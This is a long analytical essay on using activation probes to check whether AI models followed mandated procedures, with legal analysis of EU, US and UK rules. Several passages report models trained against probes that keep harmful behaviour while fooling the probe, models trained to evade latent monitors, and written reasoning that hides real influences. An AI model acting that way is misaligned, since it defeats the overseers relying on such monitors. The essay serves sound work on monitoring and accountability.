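Sparse autoencoder features need a separate check after compression. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B to 6 bits. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, worsened by only 4%, but just 51% of active features still behaved nearly as before. At 8 bits, 99% did. Duan used the crudest rounding method, and most of the affected features were blurred rather than lost. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports no major effect at 4 or 8 bits, but it counts neurons that never activate, which would not detect blurring. The damage is a greater concern for a reviewer who relies on a single feature's label than for one who uses a linear probe, which pools thousands of numbers.

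An update can also change the conduct that the probe is supposed to detect. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* shows that a model can pass all the standard behavioural tests and then become severely misaligned after one harmless-looking update. A tester should therefore repeat the behavioural tests and the swaps on each new version, as well as the probe's own validation.

### Revised guidelines and unfamiliar cases

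A probe can go out of date when the guideline changes, even if the model stays the same. A model that adds a point for female sex follows the European stroke guideline of 2020 but, with the same activations and recommendation, deviates from the 2024 edition. The tester then has to relabel the training runs and refit the probe. If the tester recorded which score the model used in the original swaps, relabelling takes no new runs. If the guideline's text is in the prompt, the tester has to repeat the runs with the new text, because the model may reason differently.

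Unfamiliar wording mainly makes the threshold unreliable. Tsatsos set one threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught between 19% and 34% of toxic prompts from another collection. Something similar could happen when a probe validated on one hospital's referral letters is used at a hospital with a different template.

Given these results, a reasonable schedule would be:

| What changed | What the tester should do |
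|---|---|
| Compression | Rerun the validation cases, and recheck any labelled features |
| Fine-tuning or a new version | Relabel by swaps, refit the probe, set a new threshold and validate it |
| The guideline | Relabel the runs (repeating them if the guideline is in the prompt), then refit and validate |
| The prompt template or the kind of case | Test on new cases and set a new threshold; refit if the AUROC has fallen |

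Each time the model changes, certifying that the probe's false-positive rate is below 1% takes at least 299 independent compliant cases. A model that changes monthly would therefore need about 3,600 a year, plus enough real deviations to measure what the probe misses. For regulated work, it may be easier to freeze the model and accept that it will fall behind newer ones.

### Good scores without good conduct

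A vendor can weaken a probe simply by choosing between models. Suppose it has two candidates and tests each on 10,000 cases, with a false-positive rate of 1% for both:

| | Deviations | Share the probe catches | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 500 | 80% | 495 |
| Model B | 600 | 40% | 334 |

The vendor picks Model B because it has fewer flags. B deviates from the procedure more often, but its deviations happen to be harder for this probe to detect. This happened without anyone cheating, and it becomes more likely as the vendor compares more candidates.

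Training on the probe's score applies the same pressure thousands of times. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes the danger as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models to be less harmful using only a probe's score and a penalty for drifting from the original model. When the probe stayed fixed, the models' scores improved but their harmful behaviour persisted. When the researchers refitted the probe after every training step, harmful answers became much rarer, and a new probe could still detect harmfulness about as well as in the original model.

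When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one retrained model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, taking "bomb" as slang for delicious. The answer was harmless, but it wasn't a refusal. Similarly, a model trained against a probe for deference might stop deferring to the cardiologist without starting to count points.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that the damage to a probe depends on how training uses its score. If the score only rewards or penalises finished outputs, the original probe stays largely reliable. If training also adjusts the activations used to compute the score, the original probe can fail even when the unwanted behaviour has gone. In most of their settings, a newly fitted linear probe could detect the concept again. In others, the concept was either gone from the layer or detectable only with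 a non-linear probe.

Vendors may train on a probe without realizing it. A company that deletes the runs a probe flags and fine-tunes on the rest is using the probe's output as a training signal. Some developers do it openly, and *Features as Rewards* (2026) proposes using probe readings as a reward for factual accuracy. A developer can also deliberately train a model to defeat activation monitors, as *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) shows.

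### Safeguards and what they leave open

The most obvious protection is for a regulator or testing body to fit the probe, keep its weights and test cases private, and tell the vendor only whether the model passed. But a vendor could build its own probe from public cases, and the two probes would probably agree on most runs. Every result also gives the vendor a little information. If it can submit 20 candidates and deploy the one that scores best, the selection problem returns, so the examiner has to limit submissions.

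A contract can forbid training on the score, and the ban should explicitly cover using the score to filter data or choose between versions. Nobody can tell from the finished model whether the vendor complied, so somebody would have to inspect the training records. The ban would also rule out a useful method, since training against a regularly refitted probe did improve behaviour. One compromise is to let the vendor train against its own probe while the examiner keeps another, built from different cases. We don't yet know how different the two probes must be.

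A deviation is less likely to pass several kinds of check by accident than one. Suppose the probe misses 20% of deviations and a language model reading the text misses 40%. Together they miss only 8% if their misses are unrelated, but 20% if the text reader misses everything the probe misses. Angdembay and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two kinds of score, but only for one model's wrong answers. Combining methods also produces more false alarms, and a deviation that nobody anticipated may escape every method.

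Interventions on a random sample of real cases are the most direct check. If swaps on 200 randomly chosen cases find no deviation, the examiner can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.5%, provided the swaps target the right part of the network. The examiner learns little about any particular case outside the sample. The sample is also a poor test of the probe because it would contain few deviations. At a deviation rate of 2%, 200 cases would contain about four, and collecting 50 would take about 2,500 cases.

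Refitting a drifted probe after each update repairs it only if the new labels are right. If the examiner labels the new runs with the old probe, the new probe will learn to miss the same deviations. Running the old probe alongside its replacement for a while is a useful check. If the new one finds many deviations that the old one misses, the representation has moved, and the examiner should ask the vendor what it trained the model on. Agreement between two linear probes is weaker evidence, since both would miss a concept that only a non-linear probe can read.

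### Where did the activations come from?

All of these checks assume that the examiner has the activations from the run under review. A vendor under investigation could supply activations from a model that follows the procedure more reliably, or run the case ten times and submit the run that looks most compliant. The record therefore has to link the activations to the model's weights, the full prompt and the answer that the clinician or auditor received.

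Signed logs are the easiest way to start. As soon as the run ends, the system computes a short fingerprint of each item, called a commitment, then signs and timestamps it. Changing a single number later would change the fingerprint. A common design arranges the fingerprints in a tree, so that the vendor can reveal one layer's activations and prove that they belong to the committed record without revealing the rest. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to an entire run of a 7-billion-parameter model took 5.8 milliseconds. But a signature proves only that nobody has altered the record since it was signed, so it would not reveal that the vendor had signed the activations of the wrong model. The hospital should therefore keep its own fingerprint of every prompt and answer, and number the runs so that it can spot missing ones.

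Re-execution tests whether the record was true when it was made. An examiner with the weights runs the recorded prompt and answer through the model and compares the resulting activations with the recorded ones. This takes less time than the original run, because the model can process a finished text in one pass instead of producing it token by token. The activations won't match exactly, because different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently. A probe score close to the threshold could fall on the other side of it in the second run, so the examiner should set a tolerance beforehand. *DiFR* (2025) addresses verification under this kind of variation.

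Secure hardware lets the vendor keep its weights private. The model runs in a sealed part of the chip, which signs a statement identifying the program that ran. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe this method as fast, but it requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and in the design of the sealed area.

A cryptographic proof of inference removes that trust. The vendor publishes a commitment to its weights and attaches to each answer a proof that those weights produced it from that prompt. Anyone can check the proof, and a zero-knowledge proof does not reveal the weights. The difficulty has been cost. *DiFR* repeats an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, which assumes a separate proof for every token. Newer systems prove the whole text at once. At the rates that Xia and colleagues list, 2,000 tokens would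 take:

| System | Model size | Hardware | Time for 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One A100 graphics processor | 13 minutes |
| DeepProve | 0.27 billion | Server without a graphics processor | 23 minutes |
| Attestable | 31 billion | One H100 graphics processor | 38 seconds |

The systems differ in hardware, security level and numerical precision, so the table is not a ranking. When Xia and colleagues ran zkLLM themselves on a 7-billion-parameter model, proving one layer took 249 times as long as computing it, and proving all 32 layers would have taken about 25 minutes. Even so, it is now practical to prove each disputed case, and at Attestable's speed it may soon be practical to prove every case.

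Lighter methods check less of the model's run. The 2026 lightweight scheme is a spot check in which the vendor must reveal the activations and weights along a path through the network. Verification takes 12 milliseconds and the proof is about 3.4 megabytes, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove a run of the same model.

For a probe, the proof has to cover the activations at the layer the probe reads. *NanoZK* (2026) would suit this purpose because it proves each layer separately and links their fingerprints in a chain. Including a linear probe in the proved computation would add almost no extra work, and the vendor could then hand over only a score and a proof. However, many provers first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, which is itself a form of compression. The tester therefore has to validate the probe on the converted model, and the hospital has to deploy that same model.

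No method of this kind can show that the prompt described the real patient. A mathematically sound proof may also still have to be authenticated under the rules of evidence.

### Storage

Keeping every activation takes a lot of space. For a model with 40 layers and 5,120 numbers per token at each layer, stored at 2 bytes per number, a case of 2,000 tokens takes

40 × 5,120 × 2 × 2,000 = 819,200,000 bytes, or about 0.82 GB

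A hospital with 10,000 cases a year would need 8.2 terabytes of storage a year. A probe score takes only a few bytes, but nobody can re-examine it if the probe turns out to be faulty. Storing the activations from one layer takes about 20 megabytes per case, and storing them for one token at one layer takes about 10 kilobytes. With either, an examiner could apply a new probe at the same place, but not at another layer.

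Keeping the tokens and the model is usually better than storing activations. The weights of a 14-billion-parameter model take about 28 GB at 2 bytes each, as much as the activations of 34 cases. With the tokens and the weights, an examiner can recompute any activation to within rounding error and can also perform swaps, which stored activations alone don't allow. The vendor would have to archive every version it deploys, along with the software that ran it, for as long as the law lets anyone dispute a decision.

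### Closed models and trade secrets

Many hospitals and firms will have neither the model's weights nor its activations. Customers who use a closed model over the internet typically receive only text. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that most interpretability methods need direct access to weights and activations. The vendor has reason to refuse this access, because the weights are its most valuable secret and the activations can reveal patients' details as well as information about the model.

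Bakker and Louizos suggest a partial way round this. A researcher develops a probe on an open model. The vendor then runs the reference examples through its closed model and applies the probe there, without having to release its data or weights. But some of the probes that transferred worst, in their tests and in Alpman and Altun's, predicted the model's own performance or behaviour. A procedure probe borrowed from another model would therefore need validation by swaps inside the closed model.

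This arrangement also gives the vendor the probe, which the examiner wanted to keep private. If the examiner takes the activations away instead, the vendor can no longer keep them secret. Secure hardware could in principle run the model and the probe together and release only the score, so that neither side could read the other's part. An examiner could also work on the vendor's premises under a confidentiality agreement, much as financial auditors do. A hospital that can negotiate neither could still do the regulated work with an open-weight model, which its own examiner can run, swap and archive without needing permission.

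## Do the rules ask for the reasoning actually used?

European data protection law and American credit law require an explanation that matches what produced the decision. The rules on clinical software and auditing mostly require work that a professional can check, and American courts usually refuse to ask how an official reached a decision.

A rule about decisions can require any of four things:

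- a permissible outcome. A doctor who prescribes the right drug for a bad reason has usually harmed nobody, so the patient has no claim in negligence;
- a stated reason. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), American courts uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave for it;
- a record that somebody else can review, such as audit working papers;
- the reason that in fact produced the decision.

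Only a duty to give the actual reason for a decision depends on the production claim. A reviewable record is a substitute for that claim, because the reviewer repeats the work instead of finding out how the model did it.

### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. But the information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, so it did not explain the refusal.

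The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the real assessment differed from the score the agency had sent her, the agency had to explain the difference. The agency would therefore breach its duty if it gave a plausible account of a procedure it did not use.

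The explanation must also be short and intelligible. The Court ruled out both a complex formula and a detailed description of every step. It suggested that the Austrian court could accept a statement of how much a change in the customer's data would have changed the result.

A probe score would be no better than a formula as an explanation, since a patient would learn nothing from being told that a classifier gave her case 0.12 for deviation. But the score could help a court or a data protection authority check whether the explanation she received is true. The judgment sets out no method for checking that. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had proposed one, in which the agency would also list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after the disputed score. This would work well for a fixed formula, since the same inputs should always get the same points.

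It would work less well for a language model, and so would the Court's own suggestion about changes in the data. A hospital could truthfully tell the 78-year-old that removing the cardiologist's opinion would not have changed her recommendation, even if the model had in fact deferred to it. The duty to explain the procedure actually applied is therefore stricter than the test the Court suggested for meeting it. Swaps and probes could help to close that gap. (The cardiologist's opinion of the patient is also her personal data, so an explanation that left it out would be wrong if the model had used it.)

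The right is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, so it doesn't cover a doctor's decision if she weighs the model's recommendation and then decides for herself. However, the Court read "decision" broadly in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. Arthur Cox (2025) explain in a briefing for companies that a credit score itself counts as the decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The same argument could apply to a hospital whose doctors nearly always accept the model's recommendations, although *SCHUFA* was about credit.

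The judgment also weakens a vendor's claim to secrecy. A company that considers the necessary information a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the individual may see. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian law that, as a rule, excluded access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The GDPR also lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need for their tasks, both from the organisation responsible for the decision and from companies that process data for it. An authority could argue that this includes a model's activations, or at least supervised access to the model. The Court didn't address that argument, and its trade-secret ruling doesn't help if nobody kept the model version that made the decision.

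### The principal reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had a comparable duty since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. The official interpretation adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". If a scoring system made the decision, the lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even one that will puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car.

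This duty is narrower than the European one because it covers the factors but not the procedure that combined them. The notice can list "length of residence" without an explanation of how or why that counted against the applicant.

Even the choice of principal reasons is partly a convention. The official interpretation accepts several methods of choosing them. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and another compares them with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 45 points under a system with a pass mark of 75:

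| Factor | Her points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average for all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 | 45 | 25 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 25 | 15 | 28 | 18 |
| Existing debts | 15 | 20 | 5 | 27 | 12 |

Her main problem is her time in the job under the first method and her income under the second. The lender may cite either, but it can't cite a factor that the system never scored.

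When a lender uses a points system, everybody knows which factors led to a refusal, but nobody knows this when a language model reads the whole loan file. The file might contain a branch employee's note that the applicant was rude, and the model might refuse the loan because of the note but give her income as the reason. Young's hint experiments showed that written reasoning often leaves out such influences, so a lender that copied its reasons from the model's written reasoning could send inaccurate notices without knowing it. As with the cardiologist's opinion, deleting the note and running the file again would not reveal the note's influence if her income alone would also have led to a refusal.

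The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 stating that a lender can't use a model's complexity as an excuse for vague or inaccurate reasons. The circulars are weak support today because the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 as part of a general retreat from guidance. A lender should check whether a circular is still in force before citing it. The duty comes from the regulation and its official interpretation, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

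### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and its strictest requirements cover systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness, triaging emergency patients and helping judges interpret the law. They also include AI in some products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices.

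Most of the relevant duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, blame late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The amended timetable appears in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* and in European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a briefing last updated in October 2026:

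| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency to the organisation using the system, human oversight and logs, for uses listed in Annex III (Articles 12 to 14 and 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Explain individual decisions (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, but disputable |

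The duty that Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) describes as already in force concerns whether people know they are talking to a machine, not how the machine reasons.

Article 13 will require developers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it properly. Article 14 will require that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too readily, and override or stop it. These duties are mainly meant to make review possible. A probe fits most naturally under Article 14, under which overseers should be able to interpret the output with the help of the tools and methods available. For example, a judge's clerk could use a probe's flags to decide which of 200 draft decisions to read first. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to establish what produced a particular output.

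Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* comes closer. If an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision seriously affects someone in a way they consider harmful, that person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this applies even when a person made the final decision. But the explanation might be only that the model recommended refusal and an official agreed, which would be true but wouldn't show how the model reached its recommendation. Article 86 doesn't contain the words "actually applied" from the credit case, though a court could borrow them to demand more.

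It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. It is outside the sections that the EU postponed, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) confirms that duties the amendment doesn't address keep their original dates. That suggests Article 86 has applied since August. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and nearly all of Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, doesn't apply to the Annex III uses until December 2027. A company facing a claim today would argue that the right therefore doesn't apply yet. Until a court rules on that argument, relying on Article 86 before December 2027 is risky.

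Article 86 also covers only the uses listed in Annex III. It would cover a judge's use of a model to decide whether the ambulance broke the park rule, but not the payroll test. A stroke-risk tool would probably be classed as high-risk under the medical device rules instead of Annex III, in which case the article wouldn't cover it either.

Technical standards could eventually specify what evidence a developer needs. According to European Parliament Research, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

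### Letting a professional check the answer

In the United States, by contrast, Congress decided in 2016 that some software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device, and so doesn't need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional rather than a patient. Fourth, it must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

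The FDA's guidance on these conditions, finalised in 2022 and revised in January 2026, recommends that the software describe its logic and data in plain language and flag missing patient information. The revision relaxed the agency's position on software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate. The guidance isn't binding, but developers follow it closely because software that doesn't meet the conditions can face a long regulatory process.

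Independent review works well for the stroke guideline. The doctor adds up the 78-year-old's points herself and agrees with the recommendation. Even if the model deferred to the cardiologist, the patient is still protected because she checked the score herself. The test therefore depends on whether the doctor could do without the model's reasoning, and it hardly matters whether the model used the guideline to produce its recommendation.

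However, this protection depends on the doctor doing the sum. It also weakens as the basis for a recommendation gets longer or relies more on judgement, since a doctor with ten minutes can't retrace a diagnosis based on 300 pages of notes. She may rely instead on the vendor's description of the software's logic. If the vendor says the software applies the guideline, but the model often defers to other doctors, she is reviewing a basis the model didn't use. Evidence from activations could test the vendor's description before anyone relies on it, though the FDA's condition doesn't require such evidence.

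The British audit regulator, the FRC, goes further and explicitly accepts tools whose inner workings nobody has examined. Its *AI in audit* (2025) defines explainability as how far people can understand a tool's behaviour or decisions, not its internal processing, and says that approximate explanations produced after the fact may be enough. In the guidance's main example, a firm builds a tool to pick out suspicious entries in a company's books. If the firm uses a neural network, it adds techniques that estimate which features of an entry contributed most to the result. The FRC notes that these techniques explain how inputs relate to outputs, not what the model does internally.

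The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) extends this to language models. The aim is "appropriate confidence" in the quality of a tool's output, which firms can get from four sources: the system's design, a certification process, staff education and rules on use, and human review. More confidence from one source can justify less from another. A firm that can't evaluate a component's internal logic may still use it, but may need to test it more. In one of the guidance's two examples, the auditor must read all the board minutes that the tool summarises. In the other, a tool chooses which contracts to test, and nobody checks its classification of each contract.

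The guidance even allows a firm to accept a higher risk of defective output if the whole procedure leaves less risk in the audit than the alternatives would. This is sensible if the purpose is to find misstatements, but it gives little weight to how the tool arrived at a correct answer.

The auditing standards still apply, and the FRC lists a separate risk that a firm's method may breach them even when the tool's output is fine. ISA 520 requires an expectation, so a model that simply copied the ledger's payroll figure as its expectation would fail. A model whose expectations are only biased towards the ledger is harder to classify. Its expectations will look excellent when the ledger is accurate, so a certification test that used only accurate ledgers would reward the bias. The firm could detect the bias without activations by including misstated ledgers in the test. Under the British approach,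 a probe would be one optional test among several, most useful for checking finished work that the firm can't easily run again.

In its 2026 guidance, the FRC suggests that a tool's output could include the chain of thought that led to it, with references to the information considered, to stop auditors misinterpreting the output. This can help an auditor follow an argument. But an auditor could easily take the text as a record of how the tool reached its answer, and the hint experiments show that it often isn't one.

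Neither document is binding. Firms have to meet only the underlying standards, which hold people responsible. PQ Magazine's *New innovative FRC guidance on audit and AI* quotes a statement about the 2026 guidance that firms and the individuals who sign audits remain accountable for audit quality, whatever tools they use.

### When courts look into an official's mind

American courts generally don't ask how an official really reached a decision. In the 1930s the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum rates for the agencies that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agencies sued, and a lower court let their lawyers question him about how thoroughly he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said he should never have been questioned about this. Nobody may cross-examine a judge about how they reached a judgment, and the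 Court thought administrators deserved the same respect.

The rule has exceptions. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a case about building a motorway through a Memphis park, the Court said that officials who have made formal findings should have to testify about their reasoning only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. Without such findings, questioning the officials may be the only way to review the decision.

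*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows how such a case can succeed. The Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, and said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Emails and other records showed that he had wanted the question since early in his time in office, long before the Justice Department asked for it, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. The Court held that the evidence before Ross could have supported his decision, but sent it back, by five votes to four, because the reason he gave was contrived.

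In the terms used for models, the outcome and recital claims were true of the census decision, but the decision failed because the production claim was false. Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

The Court also ruled that a judge can't reject an official's stated reason merely because the official had other, unstated reasons. A model that counts the 78-year-old's points correctly but would also have recommended the drug on the cardiologist's word alone has deviated from the guideline. But a court would probably accept the decision of an official who reasoned the same way, since the stated reason was genuine and sufficient.

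Courts examine people's real reasons more readily when the law forbids a particular reason. Under *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), a prosecutor who seems to be excluding jurors because of their race must offer a neutral explanation, and the judge then decides whether it is genuine. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), Georgia courts had accepted the prosecutors' explanations for decades. The defence then obtained the prosecution's notes, in which someone had highlighted the black jurors' names and marked them with a "B", and the Supreme Court ruled for the defendant. Activations could serve a similar purpose, as a record that the decision-maker didn't write for the reviewer, though they are much harder to read than a highlighted list.

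### Should models meet a stricter standard than people?

In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. We let people explain their decisions by their beliefs and aims without asking to scan their brains, and Zerilli's group thought the same kind of explanation should usually be enough for machines. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2021 that some situations justify demanding more transparency from algorithms than from people.

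The best argument for a stricter standard is that the usual reasons for not questioning officials about their reasoning don't apply to software. Questioning a minister takes up the minister's time, discourages frank discussion among advisers and sets one branch of government against another. It may not reveal the truth either, since the witness can forget or lie. An examiner can rerun a model without these problems, and a court can protect the vendor's trade secrets by limiting who sees the material.

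Scale also justifies inspecting a model in ways that would be excessive for one official. Suppose 200 officials each decide 500 cases a year. If one of them ignores the guideline and follows specialists' opinions, at most 500 decisions are affected, and colleagues may notice. If a single model handles all 100,000 cases and defers to a specialist's opinion whenever the file contains one, and 30% of files do, then 30,000 decisions deviate in the same way.

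People, like models, give unreliable accounts of themselves. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, yet none of them mentioned its position, and almost all denied that it could have influenced them. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment didn't mention sympathy either. These findings undermine any claim that only machines need checking, but they aren't a reason to avoid checking machines when we can.

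The main argument against a stricter standard is that it could lead to worse decisions for patients and applicants. Suppose a model gives wrong advice in 3% of cases and doctors do so in 5%. If a hospital has to abandon the model because nobody can prove which procedure it used, 100,000 patients will receive 2,000 more wrong recommendations. The FRC's willingness to tolerate some defective output rests on the same reasoning. The argument is less persuasive where the procedure has value of its own. A person who loses a case because the judge ignored the statute has a grievance even if the result was defensible, and courts set aside decisions on that ground.

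In practice, a legal duty also needs a test that produces few false accusations, but even an accurate probe can raise many false alarms when deviations are rare. It is unclear whether a court would admit the probe's results. Several procedures can fit the same network, so "the reasoning actually used" may be ambiguous until someone specifies which steps matter. A vendor under a strict duty has more reason to train its model to satisfy the probe. If every refused applicant could demand an examination of the activations, few decisions would be final.

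Some would add that the tool needs no standard of its own because a person signs the decision and takes responsibility for it. This is the British position on audit. It works when the person who signs has done enough work to have their own reasons. An official who approves 200 drafts a day has mostly adopted the model's reasons without knowing what they are.

A compromise could follow *Overton Park* and let a court order an examination of the activations only after a challenger produced evidence from outside the model, such as reruns in which an irrelevant opinion changed the result. That would keep most decisions final. But it would miss the deviations that are hardest to see from outside, in which the written reasoning is flawless and the prescribed procedure would have given the same answer. Only routine checks on a random sample could find those, and a regulator is better placed than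 an individual to demand them. The regulator would then have to decide whether a run counts as a deviation if the prescribed steps and a forbidden influence would each have been enough to produce the result. An official who decided a case this way would normally be excused, but a model that does so in 30,000 cases a year may well follow the forbidden influence the next time it conflicts with the prescribed steps.

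## Would a court admit or trust such evidence?

An American federal judge would probably not let a hospital tell a jury that a probe had proved its model followed a guideline. The judge might allow a narrower statement about what the probe measured, if the hospital had tested the probe on the same model and the same kind of medical case.

Take a 70-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation and diabetes, whose blood pressure readings are right at the limit for a diagnosis of high blood pressure. Under the simplified stroke guideline, she scores two points if she has high blood pressure and should get an anticoagulant. If she doesn't have it, she scores one and should not. The referral letter gives the readings and mentions that a cardiologist favours the drug. The hospital's model recommends it, her doctor agrees, and she later has a severe bleed in the brain. She sues, arguing that the model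 simply followed the cardiologist. The hospital offers an expert's report, which states that a probe gave her case a score well below the threshold for a deviation, and that the model therefore followed the guideline. (State courts hear most malpractice suits, but assume that she lives in another state, which lets her sue in federal court.)

### What the hospital's expert has to show

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony. The party that calls the expert must show the judge that the testimony, more likely than not:

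- will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- rests on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods;
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

A court could exclude the report solely because it wouldn't help decide the case. If the patient were the 78-year-old with three undisputed points, the guideline would call for the drug however the model reached its recommendation, so the report wouldn't matter. For the 70-year-old, either recommendation was defensible. In some American states, a doctor who chooses between acceptable treatments isn't negligent if she took proper care in choosing, so how the hospital chose matters. But if the doctor studied the readings herself, the hospital can call her as a witness and hardly needs the probe.

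Courts judge whether a method is reliable using factors from the Supreme Court case *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The factors are testing, peer review, error rate, standards and general acceptance. They are a guide, so a court can still admit evidence from a method that does badly on one of them.

In principle, a probe is easy to *test* by comparing its scores with labels from swaps, but the patient's lawyer will ask what the hospital tested. Results from an earlier version of the model are weak evidence, since fine-tuning often damages probes. A high score on new cases may also come from a confound, as it did for the probe that seemed to recognise three kinds of reasoning. The hospital seems to have no published probe study of a mandated procedure to cite, so it would have to produce the evidence itself, despite having a stake in the lawsuit.

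*Peer review* helps less than it seems to, because reviewers have examined a good deal of research on probes in general, but probably no outsider has reviewed a probe fitted to one hospital's model and letter template.

On the *error rate*, the hospital may quote a false-positive rate of 1%. That is the wrong figure, because the probe did not flag this run. What matters is how often it misses deviations. Suppose it misses 20% of them. A clear result is reassuring in routine use, when deviations are rare, but a disputed case is not a random one. If the other evidence makes it an even bet that the model deferred to the cardiologist, the chance that it did so despite the clear result is

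(0.5 × 0.20) ÷ (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.17

A fall from 50% to 17% is useful to the hospital, but it doesn't justify the report's unqualified statement that the model followed the guideline.

No professional *standards* seem to govern how an expert chooses the layer, fits the probe or sets the threshold. An expert could try 40 layers after the lawsuit began and report only the one that cleared the hospital. The hospital could answer most of this objection by fixing and timestamping a protocol before the dispute.

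*General acceptance* depends on the claim. Interpretability researchers widely accept that probes can detect information in activations, but not that detecting it proves the model used it. Some states, including New York and Illinois, still make general acceptance the main test for new scientific methods, and the hospital would almost certainly lose there. These states follow *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a court rejected an early lie detector.

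### From the average case to this patient

Even a probe that met every *Daubert* factor would only have a good record on average, but the jury has to decide whether the model followed the procedure for one particular recommendation. Courts face the same problem in lawsuits over toxic chemicals, where the plaintiff must prove both that the chemical can cause the disease and that it caused hers. In 2014 the law professor David Faigman and colleagues described this problem as reasoning from group to individual.

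One way to narrow the gap is to look only at validation cases that resemble the patient's, with borderline readings and a specialist's opinion in the letter, but there may be few of them. If the validation set contained 12 deviations of this kind and the probe caught all 12, its true catch rate could still be as low as 78% (the lower limit at 95% confidence).

Intervening on the patient's own run is more direct. The expert can replace the model's internal value for the patient's blood pressure with one from the run of another patient whose blood pressure was normal, then restore the original value and remove the cardiologist's opinion instead. If the recommendation disappears after the first change but survives the second, the hospital has a good answer to the patient's claim.

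This evidence is about her case, but it still depends on tests on many other patients. Without them, the expert can't show that the swap changed the part of the network that represents blood pressure. The patient's expert may also find another part of the network that fits deference to the cardiologist equally well, which would leave the judge with two experts who each have a near-perfect match.

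A 2023 amendment to Rule 702 emphasizes that an expert's conclusion must not go further than the method supports. The hospital's expert would therefore be safer describing the two swaps and their results than testifying that the model "followed the guideline".

### The proposed rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 applies when an expert testifies, but it doesn't clearly apply when, say, a hospital administrator gives the jury a printout of the probe score. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to these rules, has spent three years on AI evidence and proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's four requirements to machine output offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony.

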